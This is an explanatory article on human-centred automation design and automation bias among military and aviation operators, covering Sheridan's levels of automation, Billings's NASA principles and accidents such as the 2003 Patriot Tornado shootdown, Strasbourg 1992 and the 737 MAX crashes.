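# Human-centred automation and automation bias in military operators

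## People supervising automatic systems: the basic terms

Human-centred automation is a body of design guidance for machines that take over part of a person's work. Researchers developed it largely at NASA, for cockpits and spacecraft. Its central rule is that the person responsible for an automatic system must know what the system is doing. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automatic system more than its accuracy warrants. Both ideas now matter to armed forces, which use automatic systems to track aircraft, rank targets and, in some cases, fire weapons.

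Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of a US Army Patriot missile battery saw a radar symbol that marked an approaching object as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage it. They fired and destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing its crew of two, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

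### From operating to supervising

The Patriot system had found the aircraft, measured its course and classified it, and the crew had to judge the result. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer from the US Army Research Laboratory, begins with the gun crews of an earlier era, who detected aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. Guided missiles were too expensive to use that way, so commanders wanted one unit to fire one or two missiles at each attacker. This took coordination, and from the late 1950s computers helped, first by passing data between units and later by recommending which unit should engage which threat. Patriot, which the army fielded in the early 1980s, put some of the decision-making logic into the weapon itself.

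Such a system still has an operator, a person who directs or supervises it and can, at least in principle, overrule it. The operator's work has become supervisory control, which means setting goals for the machine, watching it and stepping in when needed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan came to this idea through spaceflight, as Hawley and colleagues recount. A radio signal can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed splitting control between people on the ground and a computer on board.

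He lists five jobs that stay with the supervisor: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. In a missile battery, that might mean choosing what to defend, entering settings for the threat expected that night, watching the display, cancelling an engagement, and correcting the settings the next morning. Supervisors control the radar and missiles only through a computer, which also shows them the results, so what they know of the outside world is mostly what the computer displays. Hawley and colleagues cite the observation by psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley that automation changes people's work more than it replaces it, often in ways its designers did not expect.

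### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. A level of automation is how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps. Their subject was remotely controlled underwater vehicles, but writers on air defence later took up the scale too. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* gives the motive: most people at the time assumed that a system was either automated or it was not. In the version that Hawley and colleagues adapt from Sheridan's work of 1992, the levels run roughly like this:

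1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the possible actions.
3. It cuts the list down to a few.
4. It recommends a single action.
5. It carries out the recommended action once the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
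10. It acts with no reference to the person at all.

At level 1 a gunner searches the sky with binoculars and decides alone when to shoot. Level 4 software might recommend engaging the nearest of six aircraft and leave the crew to do it. For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale, because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the operator is distracted, unsure or slow, a level 5 launcher does not fire, but a level 6 launcher does.

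Critics objected that the scale gives designers no guidance on which level to choose. Sheridan replied that the original paper was never meant to give any. The ten levels also describe only how a person or machine chooses an action and carries it out. They leave out how the machine gets its information, which is the most automated part of the process in a case like the Tornado's.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another.

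The Tornado engagement was unevenly automated in this way. Information gathering was largely automatic. Patriot's radar tracked the aircraft, and the battery sent an "identification friend or foe" query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but received no reply. But the crew had to get information about other traffic in the area by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The analysis was also automatic. Patriot's computer compared the object's flight profile and lack of reply with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, found a match as the Tornado began its descent, and displayed the symbol.

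The crew decided to fire. Their rules of engagement allowed this in self-defence, and for about a minute they could have held back. They only had to give the launch command, and the machinery did the rest. But they based their decision on a label they had played no part in producing.

The level of automation can also change while a system is running. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, and in both Gulf wars crews used the automatic mode against ballistic missiles and monitored it as it worked. When a crew switches to automatic, the computer chooses the action, while information is gathered and analysed as before. Sheridan calls this trading control. It makes mode error possible, which is acting as if the system were in one operating mode when it is in another. For instance, an operator who wrongly believes that the battery is in semi-automatic mode waits for a request to approve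 the launch, and the missile launches without one.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in "human in the loop" is a control loop. A display shows the state of a process. A person reads it, decides what to do and moves a control, which changes the process, and the display then shows the new state. When a machine can run this cycle by itself, the question is what power the person keeps over it.

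A system with a person in the loop acts only with that person's approval, like a missile battery that waits for a launch command. A system with a person on the loop acts unless that person stops it, like a battery that fires at the end of a countdown if nobody cancels. When people are out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene, as with a missile that picks its own target after launch and has no data link back to the people who launched it.

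The person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at level 10. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to classify because the machine acts first and reports afterwards, if at all. At these levels, the supervisor is on the loop only if a report arrives while the action can still be stopped.

All of these phrases describe authority, but a person can have full authority over a system without understanding what is going on. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quotes an expert on command centres where nothing happens for long stretches. When something does happen, the staff have to get "back into the cognitive loop". They had the power to intervene throughout, but they had lost situation awareness.

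### Awareness, trust and error

The engineer Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. She treats these as three levels, each of which depends on the one before. They are unrelated to the ten levels of automation. Puscas illustrates Endsley's levels with a tactical commander. Perception means knowing where the enemy and friendly forces are and what they can do. Comprehension means seeing how the arrival of several enemy aircraft in one area affects the mission. Projection means anticipating how and where those aircraft are likely to attack. A good display can supply nearly all the information needed for perception and still leave its user unable to understand what it means.

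People who trust a machine check it less, often with good reason, because verifying every output of a system that is almost never wrong uses up attention that other tasks need. Complacency is checking an automatic system less often than its reliability warrants. For example, a radar operator is complacent if, after a quiet month, they stop comparing the computer's labels with the flight schedule even though the software still mislabels an aircraft every few days. Hawley and colleagues use "complacency" to mean the unwarranted trust behind such behaviour. A definition based on behaviour is easier to apply because an observer can count checks but has to infer trust.

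Automation bias leads an operator to use a machine's output instead of searching for information and weighing it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on research carried out with NASA, separates two kinds of error that can result. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an engine gauge moves into the red, and both the monitoring software and the pilot miss it. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice although contrary evidence was available. For example, the software warns of an engine fire, and the pilot shuts the engine down although every gauge reads normal. Skitka's definition covers both the pilot who never looks at the gauges and the pilot who looks but believes the software anyway. A reminder to check the gauges might help the first pilot but would do little for the second.

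The stricter definition of a commission error requires that contrary evidence was available, a condition that is easy to forget after an accident. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, leave it out of their short definition, which is following wrong directions from the automation. They give Patriot as their example. The Tornado case is less clear under the stricter definition, because the Patriot crew had few other sources and about a minute to consult them. Someone who accepts advice that is usually right, with no sign that it is wrong this time, has been unlucky and has not necessarily shown bias.

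The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. An analyst who saw the software mistake a bus for a missile launcher last week may overrule it today, even though its record over the year is better than hers. Kahn and colleagues do not use the term, but they include a case involving the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system in which a bias against the automation did harm.

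Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. The researchers John Lee and Katrina See, whom Puscas quotes, define calibration as the "correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". This differs from trusting everything moderately. Suppose a system's "ballistic missile" labels are right 99 times in 100 and its "anti-radiation missile" labels 80 times in 100. An operator with calibrated trust accepts a "ballistic missile" label quickly and looks for confirmation of an "anti-radiation missile" label. An operator who knows only the system's average accuracy will trust the "ballistic missile" labels too little and the "anti-radiation missile" labels too much.

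### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening. Since 2017, a formal group of government experts has discussed such weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

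Whether a system uses artificial intelligence does not determine which of the two it is. Puscas points out that a weapon system can use machine learning to detect and classify a target and still not be autonomous, if an operator then decides whether to engage. A weapon with a person on the loop is still autonomous, since it can fire without that person doing anything. By this test, Patriot can be either, depending on the mode its crew has selected.

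In decision support, the operator's approval may be the only check that keeps a wrong recommendation from leading to a strike. If operators approve every recommendation, a system with a human in the loop will hit the same targets as one without, after a short delay. Kahn and colleagues conclude from case studies that include cars, airliners and air defence that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident or error.

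The operator of an autonomous weapon can make mistakes both before activating it and while it is running. Before activation, somebody chooses the types of target, the area and how long the weapon may operate, and a person who overestimates what the weapon can tell apart will set those limits too wide. Once it is running, a supervisor may have to notice that conditions on the ground no longer match the plan, and switch it off. Puscas treats the operator's interface as critical to control because it allows both the monitoring and the switching off. A supervisor who has stopped looking at the interface, or who believes everything it shows, cannot use it effectively for either.

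## NASA's principles for human-centred automation

Airline pilots, too, went from operating machines to supervising them. They relied on autopilots for long flights by the 1930s, and by 1980 microprocessors were small and cheap enough to do much of what a cockpit crew still did by hand. In the NASA paper *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that the question was now whether a machine should do such a job, not whether it could.

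Wiener and Curry recognised that automation had benefits. Far fewer airliners had flown into terrain since 1974, when the US Congress required them to carry an alarm that sounds if the ground is too close. Automation could also save fuel, and one analysis found that a 3 per cent saving could raise a large airline's profits by 23 per cent. But Wiener and Curry doubted that a machine removes human error by taking over a human task, and they suspected that cockpits might already have more automation than was good for safety.

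In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 approaching Miami saw that an indicator light for the landing gear had not come on. They flew level at 2,000 feet on autopilot while they removed the lamp to check it. The autopilot disengaged without any of them noticing, and the aircraft descended in a slow spiral into the ground. The night was clear, the instruments worked, and an altitude alert had chimed in the cockpit.

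In March 1979, a Swift Aire Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, crashed into the Pacific off Los Angeles. Pilots sometimes shut down the wrong engine in an emergency. To prevent this, the aircraft had a device that sensed a loss of engine power and feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to cut drag. Just after take-off, a broken hydraulic hose caused the device to feather the right propeller, although the right engine had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still producing thrust.

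Wiener and Curry count alarms as a form of automation. They distinguish control automation, in which the machine flies and the pilot monitors it, from monitoring automation, in which the pilot flies and the machine checks for problems. An aircraft can have a lot of one and little of the other.

### The airlines ask for a philosophy

Highly automated airliners had a good safety record. The Boeing 757 and 767 had one fatal accident between them in about ten years of service. But *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) identified a new class of accident, caused partly by the automation or by the crew's interaction with it. Charles Billings was a former flight surgeon at NASA who had helped create a confidential scheme for reporting aviation incidents.

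Some of his cases involved automation that had worked well for years. The crews of a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas apparently did not check, as their procedures required, that the aircraft was set up for take-off. A warning system that should have caught the omission failed both times. Designers intended such warnings as a backup, but incident reports suggested that pilots came to use them as the main safeguard. Forecasters expected passenger numbers to rise by 75 per cent by the end of the century, so there would be more crashes even if the accident rate stayed the same.

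In 1989 the Air Transport Association, which represented US airlines, put automation first in a national plan on human factors. The association complained of "the lack of a scientifically based philosophy of automation" for deciding which tasks belong to the machine and which to the pilot. Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) recounts that the researcher Elwyn Edwards had already listed "unclear philosophies" first among six problems with cockpit automation in 1976. Edwards also objected to the habit of automating whatever engineers could automate.

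Manufacturers had their own philosophies. The head of operations for Douglas's MD-11 said that if designers know what they want the pilot to do, "don't tell him, do it". At the October 1989 meeting recorded in NASA's *Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference* (1990), Douglas gave the example of an electrical fault that took the crew of the older DC-10 13 to 16 steps to deal with, but which the MD-11 handled by itself. Douglas left irreversible actions, such as dumping fuel or shutting down an engine, to the crew. At the same meeting, Harry Stoll of Boeing listed both the benefits and the problems of automation. The problems included boredom, pilots who understood less of their aircraft, and a failure to pass the designer's intent on to the pilot.

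### What counts as human-centred

Billings wrote his report largely in response to the airlines. He defines human-centred automation as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives", a definition that the National Academies later adopted. A fully autonomous system is by definition not human-centred, because people have no critical role in it once it has been designed. An aircraft piloted from the ground should still have human-centred automation, because a person still directs it. Excluding fully autonomous systems is awkward for later weapons policy, which uses similar wording about weapons that can fire without an operator.

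Billings gives two reasons for keeping a person involved. The first is that people can pick a signal out of noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw, like the engine failure that crippled a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. He thought computers could learn from experience only in narrow, well-understood domains, but that judgement dates from 1991 and is now out of date. The second reason, which depends less on the state of technology, is that any machine can fail, digital ones fail in ways that are hard to predict, and someone has to notice and carry on.

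### The chain of principles

Billings's first principles run as follows, slightly shortened:

1. The operator must be in command.
2. To command effectively, the operator must be involved.
3. To be involved, the operator must be informed.
4. The operator must be able to monitor the automatic systems.
5. The automatic systems must therefore be predictable.
6. They must also be able to monitor the operator.
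7. Each element of the system must know the others' intent.

US regulations make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and give that pilot almost unlimited authority to secure it. Billings takes this principle of command as an axiom. Some electronic engine controllers of the time violated it. If an engine ran too fast, they cut it back to idle, whether or not any other engine was working. The crew could not prevent this, even though a crew with only one engine left might well prefer to risk damaging it. Billings calls the controllers' behaviour potentially insubordinate.

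The principle of involvement is that commanders need an active part in the operation, either steering the aircraft themselves or directing the people and machines that do. Billings cites a China Airlines 747 on which an engine failed over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limits, but the crew were too remote from what it was doing to notice, and they temporarily lost control of the aircraft.

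The principle that operators must be involved "to command effectively" is a claim about performance, and the evidence for it comes mostly from accidents. Command alone does not require involvement, since a captain asleep in a bunk is still in command under the regulations. A commander also does not need to take part in every task. Airliners have yaw dampers, which correct small swings of the nose faster than a person could, and pilots command the aircraft well without thinking about them. Somebody therefore has to judge which tasks the pilot should keep. Billings wants tasks that matter to the flight and that pilots can see matter, because pilots resent make-work and find ways round it.

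Billings's main suggestion is management by consent, in which the automation pursues goals the pilot has set but waits for approval before starting each new phase. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it. The alternative is management by exception, in which the pilot is "on the loop" and the automation proceeds unless the pilot intervenes. Billings admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep consent from becoming perfunctory.

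**Information.** Billings writes that a commander's decisions "approach randomness" without information. New designs could remove cues that nobody had recognised as information. In older airliners, the two pilots' control columns were linked and moved when the autopilot steered, so each pilot could feel what the other pilot or the autopilot was doing. The A320's sidesticks gave neither cue. Billings knew of no harm from this but thought it needed watching.

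Information is necessary for involvement, but it is not enough. The L-1011 crew near Miami had working instruments and a chime. The 747 crew had several clearly visible signs that the autopilot was at its limits but were still not involved, so their case supports the second principle better than the third. Pilots also ask for all the information they can get and then cannot take it all in, and nobody can predict which part they will miss.

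**Monitoring.** The pilot must know what the automation is doing. In many aircraft, two or three computers make the same calculation and compare results, and the crew hear about a disagreement or failure only when it disables the function. They then have to take over at once, so they need to know what the system was doing before it stopped. But crews may not monitor a system even when they can. Wiener and Curry observe that monitoring usually comes second to whatever task events have just forced on the crew.

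Automated systems have to be predictable because pilots detect faults by comparing what a system is doing with what it normally does. Billings describes high-performance aircraft that climbed towards a selected altitude so fast that pilots did not trust the automation to level off in time. They stepped in to slow the climb, which cancelled the levelling-off function. The system had been working correctly, but behaviour that its designers could predict did not look predictable to the pilots.

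Meeting this principle makes the previous one harder to meet, because people check a machine less when they trust it. Wiener and Curry thought that moderately reliable equipment might be the most insidious, because it gives crews the impression of high reliability and they may be unable to cope when it fails. Crews learn to handle faults in unreliable equipment, and they rarely need to in very reliable equipment.

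**Monitoring the operator.** Automation should monitor its operators because people also fail. At least twice, pilots of a twin-engine airliner cut off the fuel to both engines shortly after take-off, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controllers. Software could have asked them to confirm the action. This principle rests on human fallibility rather than the axiom of command, and it conflicts with that axiom when the machine forbids an action instead of questioning it. Such monitoring is also limited because, as Billings points out, a computer cannot distinguish a pilot who has decided to do nothing from one who has failed to act.

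A person or machine can monitor another effectively only by knowing its intent, or what it is trying to do. A machine's intent is the goals and next steps in its program. Pilots tell air traffic control their intent by filing a flight plan, and tell the aircraft's computer by entering one. This communication tends to fail when plans change. In one study of incident reports, handling an in-flight emergency led to a second problem in about a third of cases, most often involving another aircraft. Billings thinks better communication of intent would probably have prevented some of these problems.

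### Ten attributes and their conflicts

Billings also lists ten attributes that automation should have. He pairs them, an idea he took from Delmar Fadden of Boeing, because more of one often means less of the other.

| Attribute | Its counterpart |
|---|---|
| Accountable: explains its actions on request | Subordinate: leaves command to the pilot, except in situations defined beforehand |
| Predictable: behaves as experience suggests it will | Adaptable: changes with circumstances and offers a range of options |
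| Comprehensible: simple enough for a pilot to understand | Flexible: suits pilots of differing skill and habits |
| Dependable: does what the pilot orders and never makes matters worse | Informative: keeps the pilot up to date |
| Error-resistant: makes mistakes hard to commit | Error-tolerant: catches mistakes or limits their effects |

The autopilot's adaptability caused trouble in 1976, when a wide-body airliner scraped its tail on landing. None of the crew had noticed that the autopilot was still engaged, in a mode that let the pilots steer through it. Some airlines later disabled that mode, giving up some flexibility so that crews could more easily follow what the aircraft was doing. Military pilots have limited their own options in a similar way. Studies of advanced strike aircraft found that pilots rarely used more than a few of the available attack modes and became very good at those.

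Dependability and informativeness conflict in alarms. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer dangers but gives more false warnings, and crews then stop believing it. Sometimes, though, disbelieving it is too dangerous. Wiener and Curry describe a Texas International DC-9 at Denver whose stall warning went off at about 150 knots, just as the pilots were due to raise the nose. Speed and attitude were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before. They abandoned the take-off anyway, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The warning was false, but if it had been true, continuing could have been much worse.

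An aircraft needs both error resistance and error tolerance, and the two do not conflict. One crew entered their starting latitude as north when they were in the southern hemisphere, and neither they nor the navigation system detected the error until after take-off. A clearer keyboard or display might have prevented the mistake (resistance), and a check of the entry might have caught it (tolerance). Where other attributes conflict, Billings wants designers to favour keeping the person in the loop.

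### Guidelines for displays

The last part of the 1991 report contains guidelines for designers, including a set on what Billings calls information automation. Every display should help maintain situation awareness. Designers should assume that pilots will rely on reliable automation, "because they will". Displays should therefore show critical information only if it is reliable, and pilots should be able to access the data from which a computer derived it. Billings expected decision-support systems to be especially troublesome, since a poor decision may be much harder to spot than a faulty pump or valve.

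Pilots should be able to see the state of both the automation and whatever it controls. Several manufacturers had adopted a "dark cockpit", in which panels stay unlit when everything is normal. This reduces clutter, but an unlit panel can also mean that the indicator has failed. Billings wants a positive sign that the automation is still monitoring. He also suggests showing a trend before a reading reaches the alarm threshold, which gives pilots time to think and may increase their trust in the monitoring.

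Another guideline is that less information is generally better than more, if it is the right information for the circumstances. Billings sees no conflict between this and keeping the pilot informed, as long as designers understand what a pilot needs to know at a given moment. That is much harder for an emergency no designer foresaw than for a routine approach, and such emergencies are one of his main reasons for having a pilot. His partial remedy is to take secondary data off the screen but keep it available on request.

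### Limits a pilot cannot exceed

The principle of command was hardest to apply in fly-by-wire aircraft, where the pilot's controls send signals to a computer and the computer moves the control surfaces. Designers can program limits into the computer. The A320 had hard limits. In normal operation, the pilot could not use the stick to take the aircraft beyond set values of bank, pitch or angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The MD-11 had soft limits, which pilots could override by applying extra force. Earlier fighters had differed in the same way, with hard limits in the American F-16 and soft ones in the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27. The airliner dispute is best known as one between Airbus and Boeing, because Boeing later chose soft limits for its 777.

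Hard limits can stop a pilot's mistake from becoming a stall, and Billings counts them among the ways to make an aircraft error-tolerant. But he objects that a pilot may occasionally need the aircraft's full performance. He cites a crew who banked 50 degrees to avoid a collision, which is weak evidence because the A320 allows up to 67 degrees. His better evidence is that several crews had exceeded the permitted load on the airframe while recovering from trouble, and nearly all of those aircraft survived, though damaged. Hard limits would have prevented those manoeuvres, but they might also have kept some of the aircraft out of trouble. Billings concedes that such emergencies are so rare that evidence for either side is hard to get. He favours soft limits because hard ones give the designer ultimate command.

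An argument about fairness lies behind this. Dekker recalls it in *Human-centred automation for ATM* from his time as Billings's research assistant. Under a scheme called Free Flight, aircraft would fly more varied routes, and the planners accepted that air traffic controllers would need software to find conflicts they could not detect themselves. Billings objected that people would still hold the controller responsible after an accident, and that nobody can be responsible for something they don't have full authority over.

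The argument that the person must keep authority assumes that the person stays responsible. Authority and responsibility could instead both move to the manufacturer, which might suit an aircraft with hard limits better than the present rules do. Authority alone would not have solved the controllers' problem either, because a controller with full power to overrule the software still could not find the conflicts it missed.

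The 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya involved both the pilots' authority over the automation and their understanding of it. Gawron recounts that the pilots had accidentally selected go-around mode, in which the autopilot breaks off the landing and climbs. They pushed the control column forward to continue down, but the aircraft pitched up until it stalled. In any other mode, pushing the column that hard would have disconnected the autopilot. According to Learmount, a journalist at *Flight International*, European certifiers had made an exception for go-around so that pilots who needed it late in a blind, hands-off landing would not disturb it by accident. He judges that the accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots also had the authority to change the mode or switch the autopilot off, but they did not understand what was opposing their inputs.

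### The 1996 book

Billings's second NASA report, *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996), widened the subject from the aircraft to the whole aviation system. He had warned in 1991 that computers on the ground and in the air might come to exchange instructions without involving either the pilot or the controller. His later book, *Aviation Automation* (1996), therefore covers air traffic management at length, and its principles apply to controllers as well as pilots.

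The wording became more demanding, requiring the operator to be "actively involved" and "adequately informed". The adverbs address cases like the China Airlines 747, where the crew were present and the information was on display, but they do not specify how much involvement or information is enough. *Aviation Automation* also gives a fuller account of what goes wrong, attributing it to complexity, coupling (hidden links through which a change in one part affects another), autonomy, and opacity (the system does not show what it is doing).

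Researchers in other fields took an early interest. Nelson and Haney, in *Development of a Framework of Human-Centered Automation for the Nuclear Industry*, proposed similar principles for reactor control rooms, and NASA's later guidance for spacecraft has similar requirements. The old problems persisted in airliners. Gawron cites a working group's 2013 report that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to intervene. This does not refute the principles, since manufacturers had followed them only in part. But no one had run a controlled test of the whole chain of principles, which Billings drew from accidents, incident reports and 35 years of working with pilots.

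## What an automatic system must tell its operator

Billings's principle that the operator must be informed does not specify what the operator needs to know. Earl Wiener listed the questions pilots most often asked about cockpit automation. According to Rudisill, in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, pilots wanted to know what the system was doing, why it had just acted as it did and what it would do next. Accidents suggest that operators also need to know which mode the system is in, how close it is to its limits and whether the information it uses is sound.

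### The current mode

An operator has to know the mode whenever the same control or reading means different things in different modes. On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew had planned to approach from the other end of the runway, where a radio beam would have guided the aircraft down, but they changed plans late because they would have had to wait for three departures. The new approach had no such beam, so they had to set the descent themselves.

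The pilots could give the autopilot either an angle in degrees or a vertical speed in feet per minute. A button in the middle of the control panel switched between the two modes. Both modes used the same knob and display window, which were further to the right. The captain had briefed a descent of 3.3 degrees, which the window would show as -3.3. In vertical speed mode, the window showed hundreds of feet per minute, so -33 meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

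An aircraft flying at 150 knots covers about 15,200 feet a minute. At a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, it loses roughly 880 feet a minute (15,200 multiplied by the tangent of 3.3 degrees, about 0.058). A descent of 3,300 feet a minute at the same speed is nearly four times as fast, at an angle of about 12 degrees.

The A320 began its descent at the right place but too fast, at 3,300 feet a minute. About a minute later it hit a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The investigators could not establish with certainty why it descended so fast. Their chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls it "quite probable" that the crew had the wrong mode or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control panel malfunctioned.

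The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes how the panel made it easy to confuse modes. The numerals were three times the size of the letters that named the mode, and a pilot could read the letters only from directly in front. Pilots set the number and started the descent with one continuous movement of the same knob, so a pilot in a hurry could do both and forget the mode button, which was somewhere else.

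The layout also made the mix-up hard to catch. Pilots learned to check their panel settings on the main flight display, which showed the selected heading, altitude and speed, but not the selected vertical speed or angle. The display named the active mode and drew a box round the name for ten seconds after a change, but a pilot had to look almost straight at the name to read it. The flight director's crossed bars, which guide the pilot along the selected path, were centred. This normally means that all is well, and the aircraft was doing what the autopilot had been set to do.

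The vertical speed reading should have turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. Twelve seconds later the captain extended the airbrakes, so he had probably noticed the aircraft was going too fast, but he did not look for the cause. He had 162 hours on the A320 and his co-pilot had 61, and the commission thought they had too little experience of its displays for an abnormal reading to catch their attention.

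The commission uses "warning potential" to mean a signal's ability to alert someone who is not looking for it or who misunderstands the situation. It judged that the A320's displays suited a crew who knew what path they were flying, but could not be relied on to warn a crew who were mistaken about it. A display can pass a test with attentive pilots and still fail to warn mistaken ones. The A320's certification had already required an indication of the active mode, according to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and the aircraft had one.

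The displays were only part of the explanation. The two pilots hardly spoke to each other, left out many required call-outs and did not compare their height with their distance from the airport. The commission found no major intrinsic fault in how the aircraft presented its vertical path, but it knew of two similar incidents in which the crew discovered they were in the wrong descent mode only when a ground proximity alarm sounded.

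Air Inter had not fitted that alarm. According to a simulation, it would have sounded 18 seconds before impact. Crews take five or six seconds on average to react, and the aircraft needed about seven more to stop descending. The commission still declined to conclude that an alarm would have saved the flight, because crews who are sure of their position sometimes dismiss an alarm as false. At one major airline, crews had continued the approach after 60 per cent of some 300 alarms.

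The commission's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) asked for the selected value to appear on the main flight display and for the panel to show it in ordinary units. Airbus later changed the panel so that a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as -3300.

### What it is doing and what it will do next

A mode's name helps a pilot only if the pilot knows what the aircraft does in that mode. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied this with airline pilots who used the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, a computer that can fly most of a route by itself. The system gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude.

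For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) sent a survey to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies (15 per cent). About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. These percentages are uncertain because few pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been the most likely to do so. The incidents the respondents described are more informative.

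In one case, air traffic control told a crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not enter the change in the computer. The aircraft stayed level past the point where the display showed the descent would begin, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

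The survey also produced 28 reports of mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For instance, if a pilot selects too steep a climb, the aircraft loses speed and the system switches to another mode to protect it. The rate of climb then changes sharply without further input from the pilot. On simpler machines, a person had to do something to make a mode error, but a pilot of these aircraft can make one by doing nothing if the mode has changed since they last looked.

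Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews in training and used what they had learned to design an experiment. Twenty pilots flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on questions about unusual situations.

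Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each of the 20 pilots how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots, when the automatic throttle is still driving the engines to take-off power. A pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect the automatic system, or the throttles will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know its purpose. A crew might also have to cancel the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision, but seven of the 20 could not name any working way to do so once the aircraft had locked on to the landing beams.

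These were mostly questions about what a pilot would do, so they measure knowledge better than behaviour. Two pilots said they would hold the throttles back by hand, which might have worked. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." People cannot report a gap they are unaware of, so the results still suggest that surveys understate the problem.

An Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after a mode change of this sort. Its "open descent" mode set the engines to idle and did not apply any altitude limits programmed for the approach. Pilots could select the mode, but it also engaged automatically if they entered a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot entered a lower altitude within that range, apparently without realising how close the aircraft was to its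 target. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to regain power.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to three difficulties: identifying the active mode, understanding what the system does in it, and predicting what the system will do next. A label showing the active mode helps only with the first. The other two depend partly on training, but also on whether the display shows a planned change before it happens, for instance by marking on a profile where the descent will start and how steep it will be. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) attribute continuing mode confusion to operators' inaccurate mental models and expect it to become more likely as systems grow more complex.

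### Why it acts and whether its inputs are sound

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one from Jakarta in October 2018 and the other from Addis Ababa in March 2019. GAMA's industry review, *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), records that all 346 people on board died.

Both aircraft had a function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System). If the angle of attack became too high, MCAS tilted the tailplane to push the nose down. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, and most pilots learned about it only after the first crash. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights the sensor in use gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

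The 737 MAX pilots could tell what the aircraft was doing but not why. The nose kept dropping, the control column grew heavy, and a large wheel beside each pilot's knee turned whenever the tailplane moved. The crew at Strasbourg could have found out which mode they were in by looking more carefully at the panel. But there was no mention of MCAS in the 737 MAX cockpit, and before the first crash pilots could not have looked it up.

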